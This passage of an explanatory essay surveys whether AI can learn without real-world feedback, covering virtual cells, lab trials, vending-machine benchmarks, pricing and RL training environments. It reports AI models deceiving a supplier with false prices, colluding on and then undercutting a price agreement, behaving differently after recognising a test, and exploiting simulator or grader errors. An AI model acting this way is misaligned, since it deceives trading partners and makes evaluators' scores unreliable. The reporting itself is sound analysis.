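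The winning entries still had some value. To do well on the remaining score, teams had to identify which genes responded, and Arc saw significant improvements there. The winner combined deep learning with ordinary statistics because its developers had found that AI alone didn't reliably beat the statistical baselines. A much simpler entry, using a regression method first described in 1970, led the rankings for a while but finished 15th, as its developers recount in Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

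Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder task. Competitors must predict responses in six cell lines without data on perturbed cells from those lines, but can train on any other data. Arc has increased the number of scores to six to make them harder to exploit. It expects to announce the winners in the second half of November 2026. Success would show that models can apply what they learn from well-studied cells to cells that laboratories can't easily experiment on.

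For now, virtual cells can help biologists choose which experiments to try, but they are poor training environments for AI. An AI system that practised designing drugs on a virtual cell would learn to exploit the simulation's errors. The teams in Arc's competition found such errors within months.

### Do language models help beginners in a laboratory?

Language models have learned a great deal of biology from text, and some outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people with real experiments. They were particularly concerned that AI could help beginners acquire dangerous skills.

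The study randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that represented parts of a virology project. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

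The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

The language-model group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though that difference too could have been due to chance. People with language models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

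Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

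The trial was also too small for such a difficult project. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks, but few in either group did. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a video can show things that are hard to describe, such as what healthy cells look like. This is an example of sticky information. The written tests were probably easier for the models because an expert had already put the problem into words, whereas a beginner may not notice that something is wrong or know what to ask.

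The results apply to models from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks of the trial, and newer systems may give better advice, interpret photographs more reliably, or control laboratory equipment themselves. Beginners may also become better at using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their estimate as an upper limit on how much AI could help. Still, the trial shows that a high score on written questions isn't enough to predict success in the laboratory.

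### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

An AI system can have robots, rather than beginners, carry out its experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The goal was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones.

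GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, and a program checked that the robots could make them. The robots combined the ingredients in plates with hundreds of tiny wells, usually left them for about 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each mixture had produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch.

This took six rounds over six months:

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
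|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Adjusted the stock solutions so that robots could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | Returned the first round's results to GPT-5 |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Improved the cell extract and the DNA; provided internet access, analysis tools and a paper on the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | Continued much as before |
| 6 | 128 | Selected designs using a rubric written by experts |

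The laboratory used more than 580 plates and tried about 36,000 mixtures, including additional tests. The best one produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Another mixture, at $430 a gram, yielded 27% more protein per litre than the record. The researchers took the earlier figures from the published paper, so small differences between laboratories could account for some of the gain.

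GPT-5 made useful contributions. Before it had access to the paper on the previous record, it suggested several of the ingredients that had made that record possible. Only two of its 480 plates in the six rounds had serious design errors. But the biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when people had changed the biological materials as well as the model's tools and information, so GPT-5's share of that improvement is unknown.

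People also wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the materials, and tested some of the best mixtures by hand. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators.

The project included a small test of whether software could have replaced the experiments. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots tried them. Smith and colleagues couldn't establish that the scores identified the better designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. If GPT-5 had trained on those scores without a laboratory, it might have learned to produce designs that scored well but didn't make protein cheaper.

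Even a real experiment can be a poor guide to another. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells, probably because less oxygen reached it there. When the researchers used one of their best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six were plentiful enough for a standard laboratory test to detect. GPT-5 had found a good mixture for one protein, but others may need further rounds of experiments.

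The project shows that robots can make real-world feedback much more plentiful. They produced almost 150,000 measurements in six months, which Smith and colleagues consider enough for reinforcement learning. But AlphaZero played that many practice games in under two minutes. Cell-free synthesis is also unusually suitable for automation, since results arrive within a day, a failed mixture harms nobody, and a machine can measure success by how brightly the mixture glows.

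Scientists began automating laboratories long before language models existed. In 2009, a team led by Ross King reported that a robot called Adam had formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used robots and AI to make inorganic materials, but outside chemists disputed whether any of them were new. Experts may still have to interpret the results that robots quickly produce.

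### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026, a similar argument began over a discovery that Anthropic attributed to its model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an early result from the company's new biology group. CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, comes from a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an unusual repeating pattern in DNA. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could find more such systems.

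Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic estimated that the analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks or months, and said that its own scientists had given "only high-level direction".

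A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively during that research, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with the model.

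The match doesn't prove that Claude used his work. The DNA was in a database, so the agents could have found the same pattern independently. But if Mestre's material did reach the model, an expert had supplied part of what looked like an unaided discovery. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart because, as Cotra said when discussing transfer, they don't know what the model learned from.

The dispute is about who found the pattern first, but nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing. The research has not been peer reviewed.

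On either account, the agents greatly shortened the search, but they were searching DNA that other people had collected from nature, and biologists will still have to run experiments to find out what the system does. Anthropic seems to agree, since it built a physical laboratory for its biology group.

### Medicines and human trials

New medicines go through a longer series of tests. In phase 1, researchers give a drug to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to check its safety and find a suitable dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works in patients, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. According to Arc Institute, about 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, because they don't work well enough or have unintended effects.

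Drugs that AI helped to discover have a mixed early record in clinical trials. A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that they passed phase 1 more often than drugs had in the past. Their phase 2 success rate was close to the historical average, though few had got that far. This pattern makes sense if AI is good at designing molecules that the body can absorb and tolerate, but not yet better than earlier methods at choosing which biological process to target.

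A higher success rate in phase 1 has a limited effect on the overall success rate because a drug has to pass every phase. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drugs pass phase 1, 30% of those pass phase 2, and 60% of those pass phase 3. The overall success rate is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 9%. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 90% and changed nothing else, the overall rate would rise to only about 16%.

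No existing simulator can replace phase 2 trials. These trials test whether changing a process in the body will improve a patient's disease, and often nobody knows the answer in advance. The drug may act on several organs, the immune system may respond to it, and patients differ in their genes, other illnesses and habits. Models that can't reliably identify which genes will respond in a dish of identical cells are far from predicting all this.

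AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 100,000 known ones. Far fewer clinical trials have been completed, each covers one drug under particular conditions, and when a trial fails, researchers often can't tell why the drug didn't work. They can't run millions more, because every trial exposes people to risk.

### Amodei's case for faster biology

Despite these limits, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He imagines AI achieving this by doing everything a biologist does, including inventing new measuring techniques and directing experiments in real laboratories, rather than by thinking alone.

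He argues that a few discoveries, particularly new ways to measure or change what happens in cells, account for much of the progress in biology, and that many of them could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the repeats in CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to turn the system into a tool for editing genes. If they were missing an idea rather than an experiment, many capable AI researchers working in parallel could have found it earlier.

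The enzyme search is a modest example of what he has in mind, because it reduced weeks of analysis to a day. The work with Ginkgo supports another part of his argument, that AI can run more experiments and choose them better. Neither comes close to the speed he predicts, but both used early versions of the technology.

Amodei also thinks AI could shorten clinical trials. Many are long and large because the drugs have small effects, which are hard to distinguish from chance. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. More effective drugs would therefore be quicker to test. Better laboratory models could also rule out more of the drugs that would fail before they reached patients.

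This argument is compatible with much of what Narayanan says about learning from the real world. Amodei's prediction depends on getting more information from each experiment, while the fastest forecasts of self-improvement assume that very few experiments are needed. Transformer notes that Amodei also expects delays from experiments that must be done in sequence, and that it might take 60 years for AI to learn which medicines slow ageing.

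Researchers might avoid some of that wait by measuring an early sign of slower ageing, such as a change in the blood. They would first have to show that the sign predicts how long people live. Stored blood samples from people who have since died could help, but those people never took the new drug. The drug might improve the blood test results without lengthening anyone's life, and researchers could find out only by following people who took it for many years.

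## Business strategy: simulated shops, real shops and markets that react

Customers, suppliers and rival firms, unlike cells or circuit boards, can change their behaviour in response to a company's plan. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has had language models run both simulated and real shops, so we can compare the two fairly directly.

### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model researched products, ordered them from wholesalers by email, set prices, and told a second AI agent when to restock the machine. Its score was its final net worth, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

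Software stood in for everyone else. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the suppliers' replies using information about real wholesalers. It also guessed three numbers for each product: a reference price, the daily sales at that price, and the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% rise in price. In a simple version of the calculation:

sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price)

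Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. A price of $2.20 is 10% above the reference price, so sales fall by 15% to 8.5. The program then adjusts the figure for the weather, the day, the month and the variety of products, and adds random variation.

The score therefore came from a simulation of the task in which another model had guessed the most important numbers. The simulated customers couldn't haggle, ask for items the machine didn't stock, or remember the previous day's prices.

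Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs. One person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844, but we can't judge from one novice how a skilled shopkeeper would do. Claude was also unreliable. In its shortest run, it mistook goods on order for goods that had arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 daily fee.

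### A harder version, and the scores in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance. After running real vending machines, Andon Labs added problems to the simulation: some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Swift's developers also used real flights to correct their simulator, but Andon Labs had to decide for itself which difficulties to copy.

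In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. It also reports that computing fees for a simulated year were $104 with Sol and $810 with Astra. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Astra's average was about a quarter of that estimate.

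Scoring by bank balance can also reward behaviour that would harm a real business. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, a supplier matched a false quote. A real supplier might discover the lie and stop trading with the company, possibly long after the year that the benchmark scores.

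A model may also recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. Its score may therefore poorly predict how it would run a shop it believed was real.

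*AutoVend* (2026) lists five other simulated-business benchmarks from 2026, covering online shops and a supermarket. It also notes that an agent's final balance alone reveals little about why it succeeded.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the company's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked it and, without telling Claude, acted as its wholesaler, so the shop was partly simulated.

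The shop lost money. Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to a little under $800, according to press reports. Some of Claude's mistakes concerned facts that the original simulation had left out:

- Customers talked Claude into discounts and free items. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off even though they were almost its only customers, agreed to stop when somebody pointed this out, and resumed within days.
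- It sold cans of Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free.
- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind.
- After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, other people wanted them too. Claude bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost.

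Vending-Bench had predicted one kind of failure quite well. On the morning of 1 April, Claude told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This resembled the simulated runs in which a model lost track of its situation and kept acting on a false belief.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the business and expanded it to New York and London. They had better tools for tracking costs and customers, and another AI agent acted as chief executive. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claude check a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The chief executive helped less, because it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. IntuitionLabs' *Andon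 Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic made the changes at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Less friendly customers still caused trouble. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal set out to persuade the AI running a similar machine in their office to give things away, and they succeeded. The machine started with $1,000. Futurism reports that the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

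Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists poor long-term planning and susceptibility to manipulation among the problems in Andon Labs' real businesses, including these two. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) places all seven of the early vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. People there may enjoy tricking an AI more than most shoppers would, but any business that handles money has to deal with a few people who try to trick it.

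Real work is still difficult for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Hayek and the demand for tungsten cubes

A better simulator could include free drinks and persuasive customers. Its designers probably wouldn't have thought to include tungsten cubes, because records of office snack sales wouldn't have shown any demand for them.

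The economist Friedrich Hayek described the general problem in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued against the idea that a central planner with enough data could run an economy. He wrote that much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which boats are leaving half empty. Statistics lose this knowledge because they group together things that differ in ways that matter to the people involved.

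Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know about the mine. A planner would have to collect facts about every mine and every use of tin, and keep them up to date.

Unlike the shipper's knowledge, some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. People often don't know whether they would buy an unfamiliar product until somebody offers it at a price. Hayek later described competition as a procedure for discovering such facts. Reed uses this argument to claim that no simulator, however intelligent, could generate the data that AI needs for some kinds of work.

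But human shopkeepers don't know these preferences in advance either. To do better than them, an AI would only have to guess better, or try more offers and learn faster from the results. Hayek's argument is a reason to think it would still have to make those offers to real customers.

### A pricing rule that fails when a rival adapts

Even a complete record of past behaviour can mislead a company that is about to do something new, because people may change their behaviour in response. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of governments' economic models in 1976. In older data, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so a government might have hoped to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms came to expect the inflation, they would raise wages and prices to match, and the relationship observed under the old policy would break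 down.

The same thing can happen to a shop. Suppose two neighbouring shops buy a drink for $1.50, and customers buy 80 a day between them. The rival has always charged $2.50. From its own past price changes, the first shop correctly works out that:

drinks sold = 40 + 100 × (rival's price − own price)

The shop's most profitable price is $2.20 if the rival charges $2.50. The shop would sell 70 drinks and make 70 × $0.70, or $49 a day, instead of $40. But the rival would then sell only ten drinks, so it would have a strong reason to cut its own price.

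| Situation | Shop's price | Rival's price | Shop's daily profit | Rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $2.50 | $2.50 | $40 | $40 |
| What the shop expects | $2.20 | $2.50 | $49 | $10 |
| The rival matches the cut | $2.20 | $2.20 | $28 | $28 |
| Both keep adjusting | $1.90 | $1.90 | $16 | $16 |

The last row shows where prices settle if each shop repeatedly picks the best reply to the other's latest price. The shop's formula described customers correctly throughout, but it wrongly treated the rival's price as fixed because that price had never changed in the data.

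Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what they can do, so that their responses to a new policy can be calculated. Andon Labs does something similar in Vending-Bench Arena, where several AI agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. In a July 2026 game, all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to agree on a minimum price of $2.15 and then immediately charged $2.14.

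Competition reduced everyone's earnings. The July figures in this table for the arena come from TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 (July) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 (July) |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September) |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September) |
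| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September) |

Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a shop alone but slightly worse when they competed, so skill at running a shop alone doesn't fully determine which model wins in a market.

A simulation can therefore contain rivals that adapt, as AlphaZero's opponent did. But the right strategy in a market depends on which rivals a company meets. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A system that had learned to trade against Opus 5 would have wrongly predicted the behavior of Opus 5.5, released two months later. Human competitors could differ from both models, and they also have to obey laws against price-fixing.

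### How often are experts right without feedback?

If experienced people could reliably tell which business ideas would work, their judgement might be a good enough verifier to train an AI. Large software companies have incidentally tested whether they can, through controlled online experiments on new ideas. These show the old version of a page to some randomly chosen users and the new version to others.

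Only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, according to Ronny Kohavi, who led the company's experimentation team, and his colleagues. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) puts the share at about 10–20% for Google and for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. People had thought all these ideas were promising enough to build. Experts also underrate good ideas. An employee's suggestion for displaying ads on Bing waited for months as a low priority, then raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States.

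These products were already good, so most of the obvious improvements had been made. Experts might do better with a neglected website. Still, an AI trained to satisfy such experts would have learned to produce many ideas that users didn't respond to.

The same experiments show that real-world feedback can be fast and plentiful for a company with millions of users. It is much scarcer for a small one. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is:

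n = 16σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. If 5% of visitors buy something, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.25%, the company needs about 122,000 visitors in each group. A shop with 50 visitors a day would take 13 years to fill both groups. Decisions such as whether to enter a new country are even harder to test, because a company usually makes them once.

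Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice on real businesses in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no difference to average performance. Entrepreneurs who were doing well before the trial gained about 15–20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those who were doing badly did about 8–10% worse.

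The trial used an old model that couldn't see the businesses it was advising. The stronger entrepreneurs were probably better at recognising which suggestions suited them, which would explain the split. Advice to cut prices, for example, can sound equally sensible to an owner whose shop would gain customers and to one whose shop would only lose its margin. A rater who judged the advice by how it read could have scored both conversations highly.

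### Simulated customers and markets

Language models may imitate customers far better than the formula in Vending-Bench does. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions in the role of each person. The model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

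If this worked for purchases, a company could try thousands of offers on simulated customers before making any to real ones. It would still need the interviews, but a two-hour conversation is much less to collect than a record of everything a person has bought. The obvious weakness is that people can say they would buy something without spending any money, so their answers may not match what they would actually buy. The simulated people were also less accurate in the economic games Park and colleagues tested than on the survey.

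*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) describes another problem, which arises when prices are varied. If a researcher asks a simulated shopper about a drink at $2 and then at $3, changing nothing else in the question, the model may assume that the $3 drink is better or that prices are higher everywhere, because these often go together in the text it learned from. Its answers can then make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Specifying more of the situation can reduce the problem, but the researcher has to know which details matter.

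Results from a simulated market have also been consistent with later evidence from a real one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by answering a price cut with a temporary price war. Assad and colleagues later studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

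This is a substantial success for simulation, because the result came from how rivals react to each other and needed little information about real customers. But it was a warning about what could happen, and measuring the effect at the petrol stations required real prices.

### Learning to forecast from past events

Forecasting offers another way round the shortage of feedback. History has already settled millions of questions, so a training program can ask a model for probabilities and score them against what really happened. One common measure is the Brier score:

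score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters expect their best average score when they give the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while an overconfident 90% scores 0.25.

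These scores come from real events, yet they are almost as easy to get as a simulator's. The main danger is that the answer is already in the model's training data, so the questions must concern events after that data ends, and any search tool must hide pages published after the forecast date. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on settled questions to train a fairly small model to match OpenAI's much larger o1 at forecasting.

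In 2026, an AI won one of the forecasting platform Metaculus's seasonal cups for predicting future events. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. But one season is a small sample, and they were comparing AI particularly with teams of trained forecasters using simple software.

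Good forecasts would help companies plan for elections, shortages or changes in demand. But strategy also requires predicting what would happen if a company acted differently, and historical data only shows what followed the choice it made. For example, shops with high prices often sell a lot because shops in busy places charge more. A model trained on old sales figures could wrongly conclude that raising prices increases sales. Somebody usually has to change a real price to measure its effect.

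### Could an AI be superhuman at running a company?

Narayanan doubts that "superhuman at business" has a clear meaning. In his conversation with Cotra, he said that running a successful company depends on having an edge over competitors. If one company uses an AI that is good at business, its competitors can use copies of the same AI, and the advantage disappears.

Cotra agreed that such abilities are relative. She compared them to a proposed measure of AI progress, the share of live software problems on GitHub that AI solves instead of people. As AI improves, people use it to clear the problems it can handle, leaving the ones it can't. But she argued that people might still become unable to compete without AI advice. They could keep the title of chief executive but have to let an AI make every decision, because every other company was doing so.

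When the two shops both adjust their prices expertly, each makes $16 a day, so neither gains an edge and both are worse off than before. Yet a shop that kept charging $2.50 against a rival at $1.90 would sell nothing. Similarly, two copies of a chess program are evenly matched, even though the program plays better than people. A company's profit is therefore a poor measure of its AI's ability once its rivals have the same AI. A better test would have companies run by people, by AI, and by both together compete in the same market.

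Narayanan accepted that companies will come to depend on AI and compared this to their dependence on the internet. He expects what it means to run a company to keep changing over decades, as AI takes over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Cotra thinks the transition could take only a few years and begin inside AI companies, where outsiders wouldn't see it. She asked whether he would change his mind if those companies' internal records showed AI systems leading teams, making procurement decisions and moving large sums of money. He said such records would be really strong evidence.

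## Who writes the tests: experts and training environments

Andon Labs decided which suppliers in its simulated shop would cheat, and used a language model to estimate how customers would respond to prices. Someone has to make choices like these for every simulated environment. AI companies now buy many of their environments from specialist firms, with tasks and scoring programs included. So whether AI can improve without domain experts depends partly on what those firms do and whether software could do it instead.

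### A software task from start to finish

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people who build or use these environments. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the files and programs those actions affect. A task adds an instruction and a grader, also called a verifier.

One such task comes from Django, a popular set of tools for building websites. Django used to search its database even when somebody tried to log in without a username. Its developers changed the login code to stop early if the username or password was missing. SWE-bench, a public collection of programming tasks from 12 open-source projects, reuses both the report of this problem and the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark does this.

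The model gets the original complaint and a copy of Django's files from just before the fix. Builders usually deliver such files in a container, a sealed package of software that runs the same way on different computers.

Two groups of hidden tests then score the model's work. Tests in the first group fail on the old files and pass once the fault is fixed. For Django, such a test could attempt a login without a username and count the database searches. Tests in the second group pass before and after the repair, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else, such as ordinary logins. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

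The builder of a training task also has to find out how difficult it is. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, about 73% of groups of 64 attempts contain both passes and failures, which reinforcement learning needs, compared with 15% of groups of eight. Companies may discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%, so they always need harder ones.

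The interviewees worried most that a model might get a high score without doing the task, for example by finding a published answer. Builders run current models on the task, read the records of what the models did, correct the task or the grader, and repeat. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

SWE-bench took the complaint, the repair and most of the tests from the projects' own history. Mechanize, a San Francisco company that sells training tasks, creates these for each task. One engineer typically spends about a week on a task and is responsible for all of it. The engineer looks for something that current models do badly, such as following a project's conventions or consulting the right colleague before making an important decision. AI agents write most of the code. The grader usually combines ordinary tests with written instructions for a language model that inspects the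 solution.

Checking the grader takes longer than writing it. In one case Mechanize describes, a model was told to put its finished work on the project's "main branch". It put the work on the main branch of its own copy of the project and scored zero, because the grader checked the original. An engineer has to recognise that this failure came from an ambiguous instruction, not a lack of programming skill.

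### What tasks and environments cost

Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website for practice | about $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, which also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

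A week of a San Francisco engineer's time probably costs more than $2,000, so a task like Mechanize's must either sell for more than the usual price or go to several customers. Two founders told Barber and Denain that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

Mechanize's founders argue that companies should spend more on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, consider a model that makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 500,000 tokens, or fragments of text, in each. At $15 per million tokens, the cost is:

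0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480

If the company uses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on computing, so saving a few hundred dollars on a badly made task would waste more money than it saves. Erdil and his colleagues stand to benefit from this conclusion. They also based their estimate on the price customers paid for xAI's Grok 4, which may be much higher than the cost of running it. But even at a tenth of that price, a worthless task would waste $240 of computing.

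### The market for expert data in 2026

The largest suppliers recruit people from many professions. Mercor, for example, hires lawyers, doctors and researchers to write training material and judge models' answers. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

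By the summer, Mercor's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that 60–70% of what it bills goes to contractors, who receive more than $4 million a day. An earlier profile, *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*, puts their average pay at $95 an hour. At that rate, $4 million a day would pay for about 42,000 hours of work.

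Two of Mercor's competitors, Handshake and Micro1, have reached annual revenue rates of $1 billion and $500 million, according to Inc. Russia. The three companies together take in about $3.5 billion a year before paying their contractors. That total excludes other large suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Slator's *Global Data-for-AI Market Expected to Soar to $21.5 Billion by 2031* (2026) estimates total commercial spending on data for AI at $9.3 billion in 2026, but this also includes licensed archives and software. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development that year.

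Some of the money pays for records of real work. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, says a record of how somebody used an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan. It also says a friend at DeepSeek advised one founder to stop making products and sell data. These purchases suggest that companies don't expect simulated practice to provide everything their models need.

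### Are experts scarce?

In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) call experts' unwritten knowledge "the bottleneck to further AI progress". They argue that low-paid workers could label pictures and text for earlier models, but that teaching a model to manage large software systems takes specialists working on the problem full time.

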